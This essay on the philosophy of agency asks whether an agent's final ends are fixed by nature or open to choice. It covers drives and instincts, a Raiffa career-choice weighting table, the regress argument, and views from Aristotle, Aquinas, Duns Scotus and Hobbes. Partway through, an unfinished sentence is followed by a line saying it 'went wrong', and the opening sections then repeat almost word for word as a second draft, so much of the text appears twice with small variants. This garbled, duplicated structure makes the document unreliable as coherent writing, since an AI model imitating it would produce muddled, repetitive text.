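# Where an Agent's Ends Come From: Given Interests, Free Choice and Goal-Directedness

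## What it means for ends to be fixed or open

An end, or goal, is what an agent acts for, and an agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a dog. A woman hurrying to the station has the end of catching a train. She wants to catch it to get to work, and she works partly for the pay and partly, perhaps, because she likes the job. Since Aristotle, philosophers have disagreed about the final ends in such chains of reasons. Some think that nature, need or evolved drives settle them before the agent begins to deliberate. Others think that an agent can choose such ends, give them up, or combine old ones into something new. Much of economics and decision theory assumes without argument that ends are already settled, because the standard models start from a person's preferences and cover only how best to satisfy them.

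### Ends, drives and interests

An end is instrumental when an agent pursues it as a means to something else, and final when the agent pursues it for its own sake. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives a typical chain: people want money to pay for a vacation, they want the vacation in order to relax, and they want to relax in order to feel good. They have little to say about why they want to feel good.

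The same activity can appear at any point in a chain like this. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, gives the example of a two-mile run. One person runs for the sake of running, so the run is a final end. Another runs for her health, which makes the run instrumental. A third wants aerobic exercise, and Schmidtz calls her run a constitutive end because running two miles is itself getting exercise, not quite a means to it. A single run can be more than one of these at once. Schmidtz counts as ends the things people do pursue, whether or not they ought to, so a miser's hoard can be as final an end as a nurse's care for her patients. Calling an end "final" also doesn't mean it is permanent, since philosophers dispute whether final ends can change.

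A given interest is a need, function or concern that an agent has before it deliberates or chooses. Everyone has an interest in sleep, for example. An agent can have a given interest without having a matching end. A sailor with scurvy in 1700 needed vitamin C, but he wasn't trying to get it, because nobody knew it existed.

A drive is a standing source of motivation that disposes an agent to a kind of activity. That activity is the drive's aim, and the particular thing it is directed at is the drive's object. The aim of hunger, for example, is eating, while its object may be bread today and noodles tomorrow. Philosophers usually treat a desire as a state that represents what the agent wants, whereas a drive may work through simpler mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports an argument that explanations of animal behaviour by desires can sometimes be replaced by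 equally good explanations by drives. An instinct is narrower than a drive, since it is an unlearned disposition to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. For example, a kitten that has never met a mouse will crouch and pounce on a trailing piece of string.

Behaviour is goal-directed when an end explains it and the agent adjusts to obstacles. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, lists the usual signs: the agent moves in ways that bring the goal closer, compensates for setbacks, persists for a while, and stops once it reaches the goal. A dog chasing a ball round a sofa shows all of them. A marble in a bowl is a problem case because it also shows them to some extent, returning to the bottom whenever someone nudges it. Ferrero leaves open whether a better description of the outward pattern would exclude the marble, or whether goal-directedness requires some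 inner representation of the goal.

An animal acting on instinct alone may be unable to give up an end it cannot reach. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a bee that senses nectar and keeps trying to fly to it despite abundant evidence that it cannot get past a barrier. A creature with something like a desire for the nectar could give up and try elsewhere if the desire weakened once the creature registered that the nectar was out of reach.

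### Source, revisability and determinacy

Someone who calls an end "fixed" may be talking about its source (where it came from), its revisability (whether the agent can change it) or its determinacy (whether there is a definite fact about what it is). Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Schmidtz points out that hardly anyone chooses survival as a goal; people find themselves with it. Yet the strength of a person's will to live varies over her life, partly because of things she has chosen, and she can have reasons to reject the goal altogether. The goal is therefore open to revision even though its source is biological. Ends that come from tradition can also be open to revision. Richardson (1994), in the *Introduction* to *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, observes that many couples accept having children as a natural accompaniment of marriage, while others deliberate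 about it. A professional who worries about population growth and pollution, for example, may stop at one child.

An end can also be freely chosen and later become fixed. Suppose a couple thinks hard for two years and then chooses to have a child. Ten years later, they could not stop caring about that child's welfare by deciding to.

Philosophers have long used the example of a frog to discuss determinacy. The frog snaps up a small dark metal ball as it flies past. Evolution supplied the frog's feeding behaviour and the frog cannot reconsider it, so there is little doubt about where its end came from or whether it can be revised. It is less clear whether the frog was after a fly, food, or any small dark flying thing. Petersen sympathises with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who doubts that there is a fact of the matter.

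People's final ends can be nearly as hard to identify. Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who begins by hoarding wealth and ends by spreading good cheer. He may have acquired a new final end, or he may have wanted to be happy all along and changed his mind about how to achieve it. Both descriptions fit everything he does in the story. If there is no fact about which final end Scrooge had at the start, there may be no fact about whether he revised it. Whether an end is determinate and whether it can be revised are distinct questions, but the first can make the second harder to answer.

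### Four ways in which ends can be open

An agent's ends are open when it can add to them, drop them, reweight them or make them more specific. That covers a lot of ground. From weakest to strongest, an agent might find:

1. New means to an old end. A commuter whose train line closes takes the bus.
2. New objects for an old drive. A boy who loves to compete plays marbles at seven and chases exam marks at seventeen.
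3. New weights or combinations of goods already valued. A lawyer who has always cared about both money and free time moves to a four-day week.
4. New final ends. Schmidtz suggests that a scholar might cultivate a love of writing because it will help her to get a university job, and still want to write after she has retired.

Nobody seriously denies the first. A philosopher who thinks that drives settle all human ends can also grant the second, and may even insist on it, because it explains how a few drives could produce so many different lives. Serious disagreement starts with the lawyer's case, which is recombination. She forms a new end by selecting, weighting or joining goods she already values in a different way.

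Specification means making a vague end more definite by filling in what would count as achieving it, and it is unclear where it belongs on the list. Garver's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book of the same name, describes a person who sets out to become a doctor but finds that the more he sees of medicine, the better law school looks. Garver reads this as dropping one end for a better one. But if the person wanted a useful profession all along, he has only made that vague end more definite, and a critic could say he has merely found a better means to it.

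A change in behaviour is weak evidence that an agent's ends have changed. O'Brien describes a hungry cat that stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog nearby, and goes to lie in the sun until the dog moves off. The cat has dropped the pursuit for now, but we have no reason to think it has stopped wanting the pigeon.

### The same goods, a different choice

Reweighting falls awkwardly between fixed and open ends, as one career decision shows. In 1957 Howard Raiffa, a statistician and expert in decision theory, had to decide whether to leave Columbia University for Harvard. In a story that Petersen repeats, a colleague tells Raiffa to apply his own theories, and Raiffa protests that this is serious. But in *The Early Statistical Years*, an interview by Fienberg (2008), Raiffa recalled that he and his wife Estelle scored and weighted ten objectives. Columbia did better on some of them, but Harvard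 was the clear winner once they had done the sums.

Petersen reduces the choice to three objectives and invents the scores. Research covers factors such as colleagues and teaching load, comfort covers salary and the cost of living, and culture includes the Raiffas' circle of friends. The total is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
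|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Harvard scores 2 points higher than Columbia on research, 2 higher on comfort and 5 lower on culture. If the weights on research, comfort and culture are *r*, *c* and *k*, Harvard's lead is 2*r* + 2*c* − 5*k*. When the weights add up to 10, Harvard wins if culture's weight is below 20/7, or about 2.9, and Columbia wins if it is above that, however the rest is divided between research and comfort. With equal weights, Columbia wins narrowly because its raw scores add up to 20 and Harvard's to 19.

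So two people could agree on every fact about the two universities, value the same three goods, and still choose differently because one gives culture a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 4. One person could also move from a weight of 2 to a weight of 4 over a few years. She would still value the same three goods, but what she was after overall would have changed. Whether she has revised her ends depends on what sets the weights.

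The weights might reflect how strongly she already wants each thing, in which case she discovers them by paying attention to herself, and choice plays no part. Or they might depend on a further end, such as her happiness. The weights would then be estimates of how much research, comfort and culture each contribute to that end, and she could get them wrong. Petersen leans towards this view. He argues that we fret over such decisions because we think one combination would be better for us but don't know which, and he takes this as a sign of some further value, complex and only vaguely specified, that the simpler ones blend into. Finally, the weights might not be set until she sets them, as part of deciding what sort of life to have.

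The fretting does not decide between these, I would have to say, if a report could speak for itself;

That last sentence went wrong, so here is the complete section again, to replace the draft above.

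## What it means for ends to be fixed or open

An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a dog, and an end, or goal, is what it acts for. When a woman hurries to the station to catch a train, catching it is her end. She wants to catch it in order to get to work, and she works partly for the pay and partly, perhaps, because she likes the job. Philosophers since Aristotle have disagreed about the final ends in such chains of reasons. Some think that nature, need or evolved drives settle these ends before the agent begins to deliberate. Others think that an agent can choose them, give them up, or combine old ones into something new. Much of economics and decision theory assumes the first view without arguing for it, because the standard models take a person's preferences as given and are used only to work out how best to satisfy them.

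### Ends, drives and interests

An end is instrumental when the agent pursues it as a means to something else, and final when the agent pursues it for its own sake. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) gives a typical chain in which people want money to pay for a vacation, want the vacation in order to relax, and want to relax in order to feel good. When asked why they want to feel good, they have little to add.

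The same activity can appear at any point in a chain like this. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) gives the example of a two-mile run. If one person runs for the sake of running, the run is a final end. If another runs for her health, it is instrumental. A third wants aerobic exercise, and Schmidtz calls her run a constitutive end because running two miles is itself exercise, not quite a means to it. A single run can be more than one of these at once. Calling an end "final" does not imply that it is good, since Schmidtz counts as ends the things people do pursue, whether or not they ought to. A miser's hoard can therefore be as final an end as a nurse's care for her patients. The term also leaves open whether final ends can change, which philosophers dispute.

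A given interest is a need, function or concern that an agent has before it deliberates or chooses. Everyone has an interest in sleep, for example. An agent can have such an interest without a matching end. A sailor with scurvy in 1700 needed vitamin C, but nobody on the ship was trying to get it because nobody had heard of it.

A drive is a standing source of motivation that disposes an agent to a kind of activity. The aim of a drive is that activity, and its object is the particular thing the activity is directed at. Hunger's aim is eating, while its object may be bread today and noodles tomorrow. Philosophers usually treat a desire as a state that represents what the agent wants, whereas a drive may work through simpler mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports an argument that we can sometimes replace explanations of behaviour by desires with equally good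 explanations by drives. An instinct is narrower than a drive, since it is an unlearned disposition to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. For example, a kitten that has never met a mouse will crouch and pounce on a trailing piece of string.

Behaviour is goal-directed when an end explains it and the agent adjusts to obstacles. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, lists the usual signs: the agent moves in ways that bring the goal closer, compensates for setbacks, persists for a while, and stops when it reaches the goal. A dog chasing a ball round a sofa shows all of them. Awkwardly, a marble in a bowl also shows them to some extent, since it returns to the bottom whenever someone nudges it. Ferrero leaves open whether describing outward behaviour could ever be enough, or whether goal-directedness requires some inner representation of the goal.

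Instinct alone may not let a creature give up an end it cannot reach. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a bee that senses nectar and keeps trying to fly to it despite abundant evidence that it cannot get past a barrier. If a creature had something like a desire, and the desire's pull weakened once the creature registered that the nectar was out of reach, it could give up and try elsewhere.

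### Source, revisability and determinacy

Calling an end "fixed" may be a claim about its source (where it came from), its revisability (whether the agent can change it) or its determinacy (whether there is a definite fact about what it is). Settling one of these does not settle the others.

Schmidtz points out that most people find themselves with the goal of survival rather than choosing it. Yet the strength of a person's will to live varies over her life, partly because of things she has chosen, and she can have reasons to reject the goal. It is therefore open to revision even though its source is biological. Ends that come from tradition can be open too. Richardson (1994), in the *Introduction* to *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, observes that many couples accept having children as a natural accompaniment of marriage, while others deliberate about it. A professional who worries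 about population growth and pollution, for example, may stop at one child.

An end can also be chosen and later become fixed. Suppose a couple decides to have a child after two years of careful thought. Ten years later, they could not stop caring about that child's welfare just by deciding to.

Philosophers have long used the example of a frog to discuss whether an agent's ends are determinate. The frog snaps up a small dark metal ball as it flies past. Evolution supplied the frog's feeding behaviour, and the frog cannot reconsider it, so there is little doubt about where its end came from or whether it can revise that end. It is less clear whether the frog was after a fly, food, or any small dark flying thing. Petersen sympathises with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who doubts that there is a fact of the matter.

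People's ends can be nearly as hard to identify. Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who starts out hoarding wealth and ends up spreading good cheer. He may have acquired a new final end, or he may have wanted to be happy all along and changed his mind about how to achieve it. Both descriptions fit what he does in the story. If there is no fact about which final end Scrooge had at the start, there may be no fact about whether he revised it. Doubts about determinacy can therefore lead to doubts about revisability, even though the two are distinct.

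### Four ways in which ends can be open

An agent's ends are open when it can add to them, drop them, reweight them or make them more specific. That covers a lot of ground. From weakest to strongest, an agent might find:

1. New means to an old end. A commuter whose train line closes takes the bus.
2. New objects for an old drive. A boy who loves to compete plays marbles at seven and chases exam marks at seventeen.
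3. New weights or combinations of goods already valued. A lawyer who has always cared about both money and free time moves to a four-day week.
4. New final ends. Schmidtz suggests that a scholar might cultivate a love of writing because it will help him to get a university job, and still want to write after he retires.

Nobody seriously denies that people find new means. A philosopher who thinks that drives settle all human ends can also accept that those drives take on new objects, and may even insist on it, since this explains how a few drives could produce so many different lives. The serious disagreement starts with recombination, as in the lawyer's case. She forms a new end from goods she already values by selecting, weighting or joining them differently.

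Specification has no settled place on the list. To specify a vague end is to make it more definite by saying what would count as achieving it. Garver's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book of that name, describes a person who sets out to become a doctor and finds that the more he sees of medicine, the better law school looks. Garver reads this as dropping one end for a better one. But if the person wanted a useful profession all along, he has only made that vague end more definite, and a critic could say he has merely found a better means to it.

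A change in behaviour is weak evidence that an agent's ends have changed. O'Brien describes a hungry cat that stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog nearby, and goes to lie in the sun until the dog moves off. The cat has dropped the pursuit for now, but there is no reason to think it has stopped wanting the pigeon. Similarly, a person on a diet may turn down cake and still want it.

### The same goods, a different choice

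Reweighting is an awkward middle case, as one career decision shows. In 1957 the statistician Howard Raiffa had to decide whether to leave Columbia University for Harvard. Petersen repeats a story in which a colleague tells Raiffa, an expert in decision theory, to apply his own theories, and Raiffa protests that this is serious. But in *The Early Statistical Years*, an interview with Fienberg (2008), Raiffa recalled that he and his wife Estelle scored and weighted ten objectives. Columbia did better on some of them, but Harvard came out clearly ahead overall.

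Petersen reduces the choice to three objectives and invents the scores. Research covers things like colleagues and teaching load, comfort covers salary and the cost of living, and culture includes the Raiffas' circle of friends. The total is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
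| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Harvard leads by 2 points on research and by 2 on comfort, and trails by 5 on culture. If the weights are *r*, *c* and *k* in that order, Harvard's overall lead is 2*r* + 2*c* − 5*k*. If the weights add up to 10, Harvard wins when culture gets less than 20/7, or about 2.9, and Columbia wins when it gets more, however the rest is split between research and comfort.

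So two people could agree on every fact about the two universities, value the same three goods, and still choose differently because one gives culture a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 4. One person could also move from the first weighting to the second over a few years. She would still value the same three goods, but what she was after overall would have changed. Whether that counts as revising her ends depends on what sets the weights.

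The weights might record how strongly she already wants each thing, in which case she learns them by paying attention to herself. Or a further end, such as her happiness, might set them. The weights would then be estimates of how much research, comfort and culture each contribute to that end, and she could get them wrong. Petersen leans this way. He argues that people fret over such decisions because they think one combination would be better for them but do not know which, and he takes this as a sign that the simpler values blend into a further value that is complex and vague. Or perhaps nothing sets the weights until she does, and settling them is part of deciding how to live.

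The fretting seems weak evidence for Petersen's answer. It suggests that people treat the question as having a right answer, but they might fret just as much over a commitment if nothing had settled it in advance. The Raiffas then told their friends and family that they were going to Harvard, but kept the news from the administration and waited a week to see how they slept. If they had treated their weights as final, they would have had nothing left to test. They slept well, but if they had slept badly, it is hard to know whether they would have concluded that their weights hadn't matched what they wanted or that they now wanted something else.

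### The regress argument

Suppose happiness does set the weights. Someone can then ask what makes happiness the right judge, and any answer seems to need another judge behind it. This is the root of the regress argument, the main argument for thinking that reason cannot revise final ends. Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, gave a famous short version, in which a man can explain why he exercises but not why he hates pain. In general form it runs:

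1. An agent revises an end, as opposed to merely undergoing a change, only if it judges that end against some standard.
2. The standard is always a further end that the agent already has.
3. An end that an agent adopts or keeps because it serves a further end is only a means to that further end.
4. Chains of further ends do not go on for ever, and they do not circle back on themselves.
5. So every chain stops at a final end that the agent cannot judge, and therefore cannot revise.

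Petersen, who asks whether a machine could learn its final goals, motivates the opening premise with an example. If a blow from a dull hammer rearranged someone's brain and happened to improve his thinking, nobody would say that he had learned anything. The argument concerns only whether an agent can revise its final ends by judging them. Those ends might still change through accident, illness or habit. The five steps also leave open how determinate final ends are and where they come from. A person could have picked up hers from her parents or a novel rather than received them from nature.

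Existentialists reject premise 1. They hold that a person can make an end her own by choosing it, with no prior standard to consult. They then have to explain how such a choice differs from the hammer example.

Richardson (1994) rejects premise 2. In *Sources and limits*, a later chapter of his book, he uses "normative foundationalism" for the view that deliberation about ends has authority only if it draws on an ultimate end that is itself beyond deliberation. He thinks people can specify their ends and judge the results by how well everything fits together, without using any single end as the standard. Kantians, and anyone else who thinks that reason itself supplies a standard, reject the same premise on different grounds. Petersen also favours overall fit, or coherence, but he concedes that one could then call maximal coherence the agent's one true and unchangeable goal, which would make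 the defender of the regress right on this point.

Schmidtz mainly argues against premise 3. He distinguishes the reasons for choosing an end from the reasons for pursuing it afterwards. A scholar might cultivate a love of writing in order to get a job, which is a good reason to acquire that end. But it doesn't follow that he writes for the sake of the job, since he will keep writing after he retires.

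Schmidtz also rejects the part of premise 4 that rules out circles. Having things to live for helps people survive, and surviving lets them pursue those things, so each can support the other. He compares the bare wish to survive to a launching pad, because people start from it and then leave it behind. He admits that someone with no wish to live could not get started this way unless another desire, such as a wish to avoid boredom, played the same role. So something given still has to start the process, but Schmidtz denies that it must remain the basis for everything the person later wants.

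## Aristotle to Duns Scotus: a last end given by nature

In Schmidtz's picture, people start from a given end and then leave it behind. Aristotle, in the fourth century BC, and the medieval philosophers who took up his work thought that people keep one end throughout their lives and want everything else at least partly for its sake. They called this end happiness (*eudaimonia* in Greek), by which they meant living well over a lifetime rather than being in a cheerful mood. They disagreed about how much this leaves for a person to decide.

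### What people deliberate about

Aristotle writes in *Nicomachean Ethics*, Book III, chapter 3, that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each takes the end for granted and works backwards from it. If there are several ways to reach it, he looks for the easiest and best. If there is only one, he asks how to bring that about, and so on until he arrives at something he can do now. If he needs money and cannot get any, he gives up. Choice comes at the end of this search, and Aristotle defines it as "deliberate desire for something in our power".

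These examples show at most that we hold some end fixed each time we deliberate, not that we hold the same end fixed every time. A doctor at work takes healing for granted, but she can later wonder whether to leave medicine.

That stronger claim requires a last end, which Aristotle argues for in Book I. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would go on for ever and desire would be empty, so they must want something for its own sake. This is a forerunner of the regress argument. It shows at most that every chain of reasons stops, and different chains might stop at different ends. Aristotle has a further reason for thinking that they all end in happiness. People choose honour, pleasure and virtue for their own sake, but also because they expect these to make them happy, and nobody chooses happiness for the sake of honour or anything else.

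### The argument from human function

Aristotle admits that calling happiness the chief good sounds like a platitude. In Book I, chapter 7, he tries to say what it is by asking what human beings characteristically do:

1. If something has a function, or characteristic work, its good lies in doing that work well. A good flute-player plays the flute well.
2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and tanners have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be odd if a human being as such had none.
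3. That function must be peculiar to human beings. Plants also feed and grow, and animals also perceive, which leaves an active life guided by reason.
4. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, or excellence, over a complete life.

Critics usually attack step 2. A carpenter has a function because other people want things made of wood, and an eye has one because of what it does for the body. Neither explanation applies to a human being as such. Aristotle's defenders reply that he is thinking as a biologist: each kind of living thing has its own way of living, and an oak or a wolf can do well or badly at it. That makes step 2 more plausible, but a person could then ask why she should care about being a good specimen of her kind. Aristotle's best answer is that she already wants to be happy, and that happiness consists in living well as a human being.

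If the argument works, the last end comes from human nature and nobody can exchange it for another. Its content is much less definite. Aristotle calls his account an outline to fill in later, and says that if there are several virtues, the good is activity in accordance with the best and most complete of them. Scholars still dispute whether he means one supreme activity (the philosophical contemplation he praises in Book X) or a life that includes many excellent activities.

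### Means, or parts of the end

The word "means" in Book III comes from W. D. Ross's English translation. Aristotle's Greek phrase, *ta pros ta telē*, is looser and literally means "the things towards the ends". On the means-only reading, the phrase covers only steps that produce an end, as a drug produces health. The constituent reading also includes the things an end consists in. In Schmidtz's example, running two miles is itself exercise.

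The reading changes how much the doctor has to think about. Suppose her patient is seventy and has a worn-out knee. She won't deliberate about whether to heal him, but she may have to work out what would count as healing him, since an operation might let him climb stairs again but leave him with more pain at night.

Happiness is a much vaguer end than a healthy knee. On the constituent reading, nobody deliberates about whether to be happy, but people can deliberate about whether a happy life for them includes children, public office or philosophy. They can also want these things for their own sake. A friendship can be part of someone's happiness without being a means of producing it. The regress argument depends on the premise that whatever serves a further end is only a means to it. The constituent reading lets Aristotle reject that premise and still keep happiness as the last end.

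Both sides can quote Book VI. Aristotle says there that virtue makes the aim right while practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, takes care of the things that lead to it, which suits the means-only reading. But he also writes that a practically wise person deliberates well about what contributes to the good life in general, not only about health or strength. It is hard to see how anyone could do this by looking only for means, because she would first need some idea of what a good life contains. The constituent reading makes better sense of this passage, and David Wiggins and Henry Richardson later built their own theories of deliberation on that reading.

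If people do deliberate about what happiness consists in, they need a way to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), a Harvard dissertation, finds in Aristotle's practical wisdom the same test of overall fit that Richardson uses, along with a trained perception of the situation that helps a person notice which of her ends are at stake. The dissertation extends this to the last end because the *Ethics* itself arrives at an account of happiness by testing opinions against one another. A defender of the means-only reading could reply that writing a treatise about happiness isn't deliberating, because deliberation ends in a choice.

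Aristotle also thinks that people get their aims partly from upbringing and habit, which shape what looks good to them. Nature makes happiness everyone's end, but the version of happiness a person pursues depends a good deal on her upbringing. In the preface to his dissertation, *The Efficacy of the Good*, O'Connell (2018) credits Agnes Callard with a reading of Aristotle on which someone without a good end cannot deliberate well even about means. On this reading, a burglar who plans a perfect break-in would be merely clever, which is Aristotle's word for being good at achieving any end, whether good or bad.

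### Aquinas: one necessary end and many partial goods

Thomas Aquinas (1224–1274), a Dominican friar, developed Aristotle's remarks into a detailed account of the will, the power by which a person wants what her intellect presents as good. In *Question 10. The manner in which the will is moved*, from New Advent's English text of the *Summa Theologiae*, he says that the will naturally wants the last end and wants other things because of it, just as the intellect naturally accepts certain first principles without proof and reasons from them. The will also naturally wants what suits a human being, such as knowing the truth, existing and staying alive. John Finnis's modern theory of basic goods draws on lists of this kind.

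In New Advent's *Question 13. Choice, which is an act of the will*, Aquinas argues that nobody can choose the last end, just as nobody can prove the first principle of a science. He treats a choice as following the conclusion of a piece of practical reasoning, whereas an end is where the reasoning starts. A lesser end can be the starting point of one piece of reasoning and a matter of choice in another. A physician takes health as a starting point, but someone responsible for a person's soul might treat health or sickness as open to choice, because bodily health serves the soul's good.

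Aquinas separates two questions about whether anything compels the will. The first is whether anything compels it to act at all. He answers that nothing does, not even happiness, because a person can always stop thinking about an object, and she cannot actively want what she isn't thinking of. The second is whether anything determines what the will wants when it does act. Aquinas compares this with sight. A person looking at a sheet of paper that is red all over cannot help seeing colour, but if part of the sheet were colourless, she could look at that part instead. Likewise, a person considering happiness cannot will against it, because it is good from every point of view. Every other good lacks something, so she can attend to what it offers and want it, or attend to what it lacks and pass it over.

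Raiffa's career decision fits Aquinas's account well. On that account, neither Harvard nor Columbia could compel him, because he could see each as good or as lacking. He could choose freely between them while still wanting happiness.

Animals have no such freedom, in Aquinas's view, because nature fixes their appetites on particular things. He considers a hound that loses a stag at a crossroads, sniffs two of the roads, finds nothing, and runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. He replies that an arrow also flies straight at a target without reasoning, because an archer has aimed it, and that God has ordered the hound's nature in a similar way. He sees a sign of this in the fact that all members of a species behave alike. Human passions can also take over completely, as in a fit of mad rage, but otherwise a person can feel a desire and refuse to follow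 it.

In its opening questions on the last end, the *Summa Theologiae* distinguishes wanting complete fulfilment, which everyone does, from wanting the thing that would provide it, where people differ. Some look for it in wealth and others in pleasure. Aquinas thinks they are mistaken, because only the vision of God could satisfy a human being completely. He would say the same of Scrooge and his hoard. On this account, the end everyone shares has very little content. We can't work out how Raiffa should weigh colleagues against friends from the fact that he wanted complete fulfilment.

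### Scotus: refraining from happiness

Hagedorn (2018), in *Thomas Aquinas through the 1350s*, calls Aquinas and John Duns Scotus (c. 1265–1308) the premier ethical theorists of their period. Scotus, a Franciscan, thought that Aquinas had left out the most important kind of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus* explains that the complaint is about time. Aquinas seems to have in mind a person who stays in the library at noon because study looks good to her, and leaves at one because lunch does. Scotus also requires that at noon, while she wills to stay, she has the power to will to leave, and that her will can accept or disregard what her intellect recommends.

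Duns Scotus extends this freedom to the last end. In *Ordinatio I/D1/Q4*, he gives several arguments that the will need not embrace that end even once the intellect has grasped it. One is that the same power wills both ends and means, so it must work in the same way towards both, and it plainly wills means freely. This is not very convincing, because Aquinas had already pointed out that the intellect must accept necessary truths but not contingent ones, so a single power can be necessitated by some objects and not by others. Scotus could answer that the intellect is never free in the way the will is, but then his conclusion would no longer rest on the comparison between ends and means.

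Scotus also argues from Aquinas's concession that a person can avoid willing happiness by not thinking about it. Turning one's thoughts away is itself an act of will. If the will can avoid willing happiness indirectly, Scotus argues, it can surely do so directly, since, as Augustine wrote, nothing is so much in the will's power as the will itself. But indirect control doesn't always bring direct control. A man can stop hearing his neighbour's drill by going out, but he can't stop hearing it by refusing to. The argument therefore depends on Augustine's premise that willing, unlike hearing, is under the will's direct control.

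Scotus's best argument concerns attention. A heavy stone on a shelf would push the shelf away if it could, because it falls whenever nothing stops it. If the will had to want happiness whenever nothing stopped it, it would keep the intellect fixed on happiness, but people's minds often wander from it. Scotus records the objection that thinking of happiness is a condition of wanting it, so failing to think of it isn't strictly an obstacle. Similarly, a fire must burn the dry wood in it but doesn't have to draw in more. Another version of his argument avoids this difficulty. Whatever necessarily rests in something present to it will hold on to that thing if it can, as a person's eyes linger on a pleasant sight. So a will that had to rest in happiness would at least not let the thought of it go.

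The disagreement is narrower than it may sound, because Scotus agrees with Aquinas that no one can want to be miserable or reject happiness as such. But Scotus thinks a person can have happiness in mind without willing it or willing against it. He thinks people can notice this in themselves when someone offers them a good and they simply don't take it up. As Lex Christianorum's *Duns Scotus on Pursuit of Happiness* (2011) explains, he distinguishes the natural will, a standing inclination towards one's own perfection that necessarily seeks happiness, from the free will, which makes choices and doesn't have to follow that inclination.

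### The angel with one inclination

A person who can refrain from seeking happiness needs something else to act for. Scotus proposed justice, drawing on Anselm of Canterbury, who two centuries earlier had described two inclinations in the will, one for advantage and one for justice. Dowd, in *And Thy Neighbor as Thyself*, treats these as roughly egoistic and moral motivation. Scholars disagree about how separate they are. Haratine, in *How Anselm Separates Morality from Happiness*, argues that justice gives the will a separate end, while others think it only moderates the pursuit of happiness.

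Both men used a thought experiment about an angel, which Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, Chapter 3, “Eudaemonism,” Section 3.2.2* describes in its summary of Hare's book. Angels have no bodies, so their choices can't be blamed on hunger or lust. The angel in the experiment has the inclination for advantage but lacks the one for justice. Scotus concludes that it could not help wanting its own advantage above everything else. Its will would follow its intellect as automatically as appetite follows the senses, and nobody could fairly blame it for what it did. Once it also has the inclination for justice, it can care about something other than its own good and hold back its desire for advantage.

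Aquinas's followers can object that this angel is a poor model of the will as Aquinas describes it. Acting justly may be part of a person's happiness, and she can value that part for its own sake. Scotus also needs more than the thought experiment shows, because an agent with two inclinations isn't free if it always follows the stronger one. He has to add a power to choose between them.

Scotus may have come to think that this power was all he needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces three versions of his discussion of the fallen angels and finds each less like Anselm's than the one before. In the last version, the inclination for advantage is just the will considered as an appetite that follows the intellect, and the inclination for justice is the same will considered as free.

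### Whether Scotus makes choice arbitrary

Suppose Anna has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday and then gets an invitation to go sailing. She judges that sailing would be better for her and that keeping her promise would be just. On Scotus's view, she could do either while having exactly the same thoughts. If she helps her friend, nothing in those thoughts explains why she didn't go sailing instead, and a critic could say that her choice was as arbitrary as a coin toss.

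Scotus's defenders can reply that Anna has a reason whichever way she goes. According to *Scotus on Morality and Nature* (2000), he holds that every act of the will comes from one inclination or the other, so she would either help because it is just or sail because she will enjoy it. This makes her choice different from the coin, and from the hammer blow that rearranges someone's brain. She has no reason that settles the matter in advance, but Scotus thinks such a reason would take away her freedom. He says that nothing further causes the will to will one thing rather than another, just as nothing further causes heat to heat.

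Scholars have argued most about this in connection with God's will. *Letting Scotus Speak for Himself* (2010) responds to Thomas Williams, who reads Scotus as an extreme voluntarist, someone who makes morality depend on what God wills. But in his Stanford entry, Williams allows that God may have had some reasons for the moral laws he chose, though none that fully explains the choice. The distinction between having some reason and having one that fully explains the choice also helps with Anna's case. It is harder to apply to a person who has happiness in view, sees nothing wrong with it and nothing better to do, and still wills nothing. In that case, the defence from two inclinations can't supply a second motive. The defence is weaker still if Scotus's last version is his considered view, because the inclination for justice is then only another name for the will's freedom.

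Aquinas has the same problem. He says that a hungry man placed between two equally appetising meals can always find some respect in which one is better. But something has to explain why the man dwells on that respect rather than one that favours the other meal. If his thoughts determine this, he seems no freer than they are. If his will directs his thoughts, then Aquinas's account also needs an act of will that no prior judgement fully explains.

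## Hobbes to Kant: passion, instinct and the power to set ends

Aquinas and Scotus disagreed about whether a person can hold back from happiness, but both thought that human nature inclines everyone towards it as a last end. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) denied that there is any such end. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), "Of the Difference of Manners" (Standard Ebooks edition), he dismisses the "utmost aim" and "greatest good" described in the books of the old moral philosophers. If he was right, something other than a shared last end has to explain what people pursue.

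### Hobbes: one desire after another

Hobbes took the old philosophers to mean that a happy person's mind is satisfied and at rest. He thought that nobody alive is ever in that state, because a person can no more live without desires than without sensation or imagination. He called happiness in this life felicity and defined it as "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another", in which getting one thing only clears the way to the next.

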